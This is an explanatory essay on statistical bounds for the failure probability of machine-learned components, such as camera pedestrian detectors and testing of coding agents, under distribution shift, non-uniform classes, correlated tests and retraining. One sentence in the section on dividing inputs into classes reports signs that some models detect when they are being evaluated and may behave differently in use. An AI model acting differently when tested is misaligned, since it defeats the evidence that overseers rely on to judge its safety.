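Bishop and Povyakalo wrote their 2017 paper about nuclear protection software and did not discuss machine learning. They made that connection in a 2021 paper on autonomous vehicles with Lorenzo Strigini, *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*. Makers of such vehicles often start with a small fleet and enlarge it as long as nothing goes wrong. They calculated how far a record without accidents justifies this. If an assessor is 90% sure at the start that the driving software has no fault that could cause an accident, then after a period without accidents the assessor can be at least 94% sure that five times as much further driving will also be free of accidents.

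The calculation assumes that neither the vehicle nor its surroundings change. For changing surroundings, Bishop and colleagues point to Pietrantuono and colleagues' method, which updates the prediction as the profile changes, and to the 2017 bound, which makes predictions robust "by accepting extra conservatism". They do not apply the bound to a vehicle, so how it would work for a learned component has to be inferred from the formula.

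A learned component is a system component whose behaviour comes from machine learning on data. Distribution shift is a difference between the component's inputs in training or testing and its inputs in use.

### Three kinds of shift

In an invented example, a camera component has to detect pedestrians, and each image is one demand. It passes 10,000 independent tests, of which 8,000 show clear weather, 1,900 rain and 100 snow. The bound at 95% confidence depends on the conditions in use:

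| Conditions in use | Clear | Rain | Snow | Fog | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in the tests | 80% | 19% | 1% | 0% | 0.0003 |
| More snow | 70% | 20% | 10% | 0% | 0.003 |
| More snow, and fog that nobody tested | 69% | 20% | 10% | 1% | 0.013 |
| More snow, which looks different from the snow in the tests | 70% | 20% | 10% | 0% | 0.10 |

When the shift is just more snow, only the shares of the weather conditions change. Snow is ten times as common in use as in the tests, so the scale factor S is 10 and the bound rises from 0.0003 to 0.003. Bishop and Povyakalo solved this problem, and padding works as it does for a reactor. With 900 more tests in snow and 100 more in rain, the bound would return to 0.0003.

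Fog is an untested class, so it adds its whole share of 0.01 to the 0.003 from the other classes. The engineers can allow for fog only if they foresee it.

The snow itself may also be different. For example, the test images may have shown dry snow on the ground, while in use wet snow sticks to the lens. Uniformity within a class then fails, and the 100 successful tests are no evidence about wet snow. Wet snow could add as much as its full 10% share to the pfd, and more tests with dry snow would not lower that limit. If the change also affected clear weather, for instance because the manufacturer fitted a different camera, there would be no useful bound.

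A change within a class is also easy to miss. An engineer who knows only the shares would still calculate 0.003, because the formula doesn't depend on what the snow looks like.

### Dividing the inputs into classes

The incidents on a reactor's list are physically distinct, but "snow" is a human category, and a neural network may respond to features of an image that nobody has listed. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) adapt the pfd to image classifiers as the probability of misclassifying a random input. They stress that learned components are not robust. A small change to an image can change the answer, so two similar pictures of a snowy street can have different outcomes. Their method estimates the failure probability in small regions around known inputs and weights each region by how often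 inputs from it occur in use.

The standard bound depends on the number of tests, not the number of possible inputs. About 3,000 random images without a failure support a pfd of 0.001 at 95% confidence, however many pixels each image has. This bound is therefore an exception to another claim by Dong and colleagues, that classical methods would need very large samples because there are so many possible images. The number of possible images becomes a problem when someone has to divide them into uniform classes.

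Finer classes make uniformity more plausible but leave fewer tests in each. Suppose the engineers divide snow images into four classes, light or heavy snow by day or by night, with 25 tests in each. The bound stays at 0.003 if the four classes are equally common in use, each making up 2.5% of all images, but rises to 0.0048 if heavy snow at night makes up 4%.

Ten yes-or-no features would produce 1,024 classes, with fewer than ten tests each on average. Many classes would probably have none. Supporting a pfd of 0.001 for every possible mix of these classes would take about three million tests. If each image were its own class, uniformity would hold exactly, because a fixed network normally gives the same answer to the same image. But almost every image in use would then belong to an untested class, and the bound would be close to 1.

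Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, offers a rule for when to stop dividing operating conditions into classes. He models the conditions for automatic trains as a set of objects and properties, such as signals, track curves and weather, with a probability for each combination. Under his "uniformity hypothesis", engineers refine the classes until the failure rate is likely to be the same for all samples from a class. A change in how often different conditions occur within a class would then not change that class's failure rate.

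Wiesbrock admits that engineers can hardly do this systematically. He recommends making the model as fine as possible, because any approximation of the real conditions is better than none. This advice is reasonable for estimating an average failure rate but less suited to a worst-case bound, because a single class with too few tests for its share of use can raise the bound for the whole system.

A study of power grids shows how much risk can rise when uniformity fails. Grid operators must know whether the loss of any one line would overload another. The full calculation is slow, so they use a quick approximation to give each possible outage a danger score, and skip the full calculation for outages with low scores. *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (Manoharan, 2026) describes a cut-off, set from past data, at which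 no more than 15% of the skipped outages would cause an overload. When the load on the grid rose, the same score meant a higher risk. On two of three test systems, between 50% and 86% of the skipped outages would then have caused an overload. The score comes from a linear formula, not a learned component, but the same can happen to any class that engineers define by a model's output.

A model that can detect a test may behave differently in use, which would break uniformity even if every task were of a familiar kind. Developers have reported signs that some of their models can detect when they are being evaluated.

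### Comparing single inputs

The uniformity assumption is unnecessary if one can compare single inputs instead of classes. If no input is more than S times as likely in use as in testing, the pfd in use is at most S times the pfd in testing, whichever inputs cause failures. But this ratio is hard to determine. It is infinite for wet snow on the lens if that never occurred in testing, and nobody can calculate the probabilities for photographs in general.

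*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that requires such a ratio. The paper covers AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps and can use other software. The developer tests an agent on one task after another and deals with each kind of failure that appears. The method bounds the chance that the next task will reveal a new kind of failure, and the developer can stop testing when this bound is low enough. The developer may check the bound after every test, whereas the standard calculation requires the developer to fix the number of tests in advance.

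If the test tasks come from a different mix, the method weights each new failure by the task's probability in use divided by its probability in testing. The developer must know this ratio, and it must never exceed a fixed limit, which has the same role as S. A developer who chooses the test tasks can guarantee a limit of 10 by drawing a tenth of them from the mix in use. This requires access to the mix in use, so it doesn't help if users start giving the agent different tasks after its release.

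Li and colleagues tried the method on 4,961 recorded sessions of coding agents. They needed about 3,000 sessions on average to show that the chance of a new kind of failure was below 10%. They drew the sessions from the same mix for which they calculated the bound, so they did not test the correction for a shift. The bound also leaves out known failures, so an agent that makes one familiar mistake in half of its tasks could still pass.

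### Failures, labels and similar images

Learned components usually fail some tests. The formula for tests without failures then does not apply, but the general inequality (the pfd in use is at most S times the pfd in testing) still does. If the camera component failed 3 of 10,000 random tests, the 95% bound under the test profile would be about 0.00078. With S = 10, the bound in use would be about 0.0078.

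If all three failures were in snow, the snow tests alone would give about the same bound. If all three were in clear weather, calculating a separate bound for each class is better. With the permitted 5% chance of error divided equally among the three classes, the weighted bounds then add up to about 0.0053.

When failures are common, re-weighting gives a better estimate. Wiesbrock imagines a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A test with 900 cats and 100 dogs gives an accuracy of 94%, and a test with 100 cats and 900 dogs gives 86%. Weighted by the actual proportion in Germany, about four cats to three dogs, both tests give 90.7%, or an error rate of 9.3%. Applied to the first test, the general inequality would only limit the error rate in Germany to 26%, because it allows for all the errors having been on dogs. Re-weighting requires tests in every class, and Wiesbrock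 warns that it changes the statistical significance of the result.

He adds that an average can be the wrong target, because a detector could meet a required miss rate of 10⁻⁸ on average and still miss people with dark skin at twice that rate. He therefore wants separate evidence for each group. In Bishop and Povyakalo's terms, this is the case where any class might make up all the demands.

The type of failure matters too. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study a vehicle's safety monitor, which can miss a danger or raise a false alarm. In their example, if the monitor fails once after about 9 × 10¹¹ correct decisions, an assessor who treats the two types of failure separately may need about 10¹³ more correct decisions to regain the earlier confidence. That is roughly a thousand times as many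 as an assessor who counts them together would need, because a good monitor might almost never make one of the two errors, so a single case of it is strong evidence that the monitor is bad.

All these counts depend on someone noticing the failures. A reactor's failure to trip is obvious, but a missed pedestrian is recorded only if somebody labels the image correctly. If the labeller overlooks half of all failures at random, the bound doubles. If the labeller overlooks every failure of one kind, the tests provide no evidence about failures of that kind.

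Li and colleagues also tried an imperfect judge and corrected its errors by checking a random sample of its verdicts. This reduced the number of checked labels from 3,045 to 896 but increased the number of sessions from 3,045 to 8,943. Salako and Muhammad describe a harder case, in which a safety monitor brakes and nothing happens. Nobody has seen what would have happened without braking, so engineers have to reconstruct it from recorded data, and the label depends on a simulation.

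The assumption that tests are independent is also less plausible than for a reactor, because images from one drive resemble each other. Suppose the 100 snow images came from five drives, and the component gets either all the images from a drive right or all of them wrong. Then there are only five independent tests in snow, and the bound rises from 0.003 to 0.06.

Salako and Zhao (2022) point out in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* that a sudden change in driving conditions can cause a series of consecutive mistakes. In their conservative analysis, a long run of successes eventually makes an assessor less confident in the system unless the assessor had a certain level of confidence in it before testing started. Salako and Muhammad find a similar effect and explain that even an unreliable system can go a long time without failure while conditions stay easy.

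### New versions and fresh samples

The bound applies to one version of a component. Retraining can change the response to any input, including inputs that the component handled correctly before, so tests of the old version don't support a bound for the new one. The new tests also need new images, because the developers may have used the old ones for retraining. Bishop and colleagues warn that the pfd of a machine-learning system might rise or fall after each repair, with no clear improvement overall.

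Their suggestions depend on the vehicle. In a factory or a mine, where vehicles do well-understood work, the operator can avoid changes. For cars on public roads, the manufacturer would have to show that no update makes the car less safe. Evidence from older versions would then, at worst, underestimate the current version's safety. In August 2026, Salako and Muhammad still restrict their results to periods between significant updates or changes of environment, unless someone extends the model. They also limit each claim to narrow conditions, such as one software version driving through a dry city junction by day at 10 to 15 metres per second.

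Another approach is to take fresh tests from actual use instead of forecasting the shift. Manoharan does this for the power grid. For each state of the grid, he runs the full calculation on a random sample of the possible outages and uses the results to set the cut-off. Because the sample comes from current conditions, the guarantee holds under all three kinds of shift. On all three test systems, the overload rate among skipped outages stayed within the permitted limit, and the method needed 29% to 75% fewer full calculations.

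This would be harder for the camera component, because the engineers would need thousands of newly labelled images whenever conditions changed. The grid operator can also use a trusted calculation to judge each outage before any line fails, whereas a car is already on the road while its camera collects the sample.
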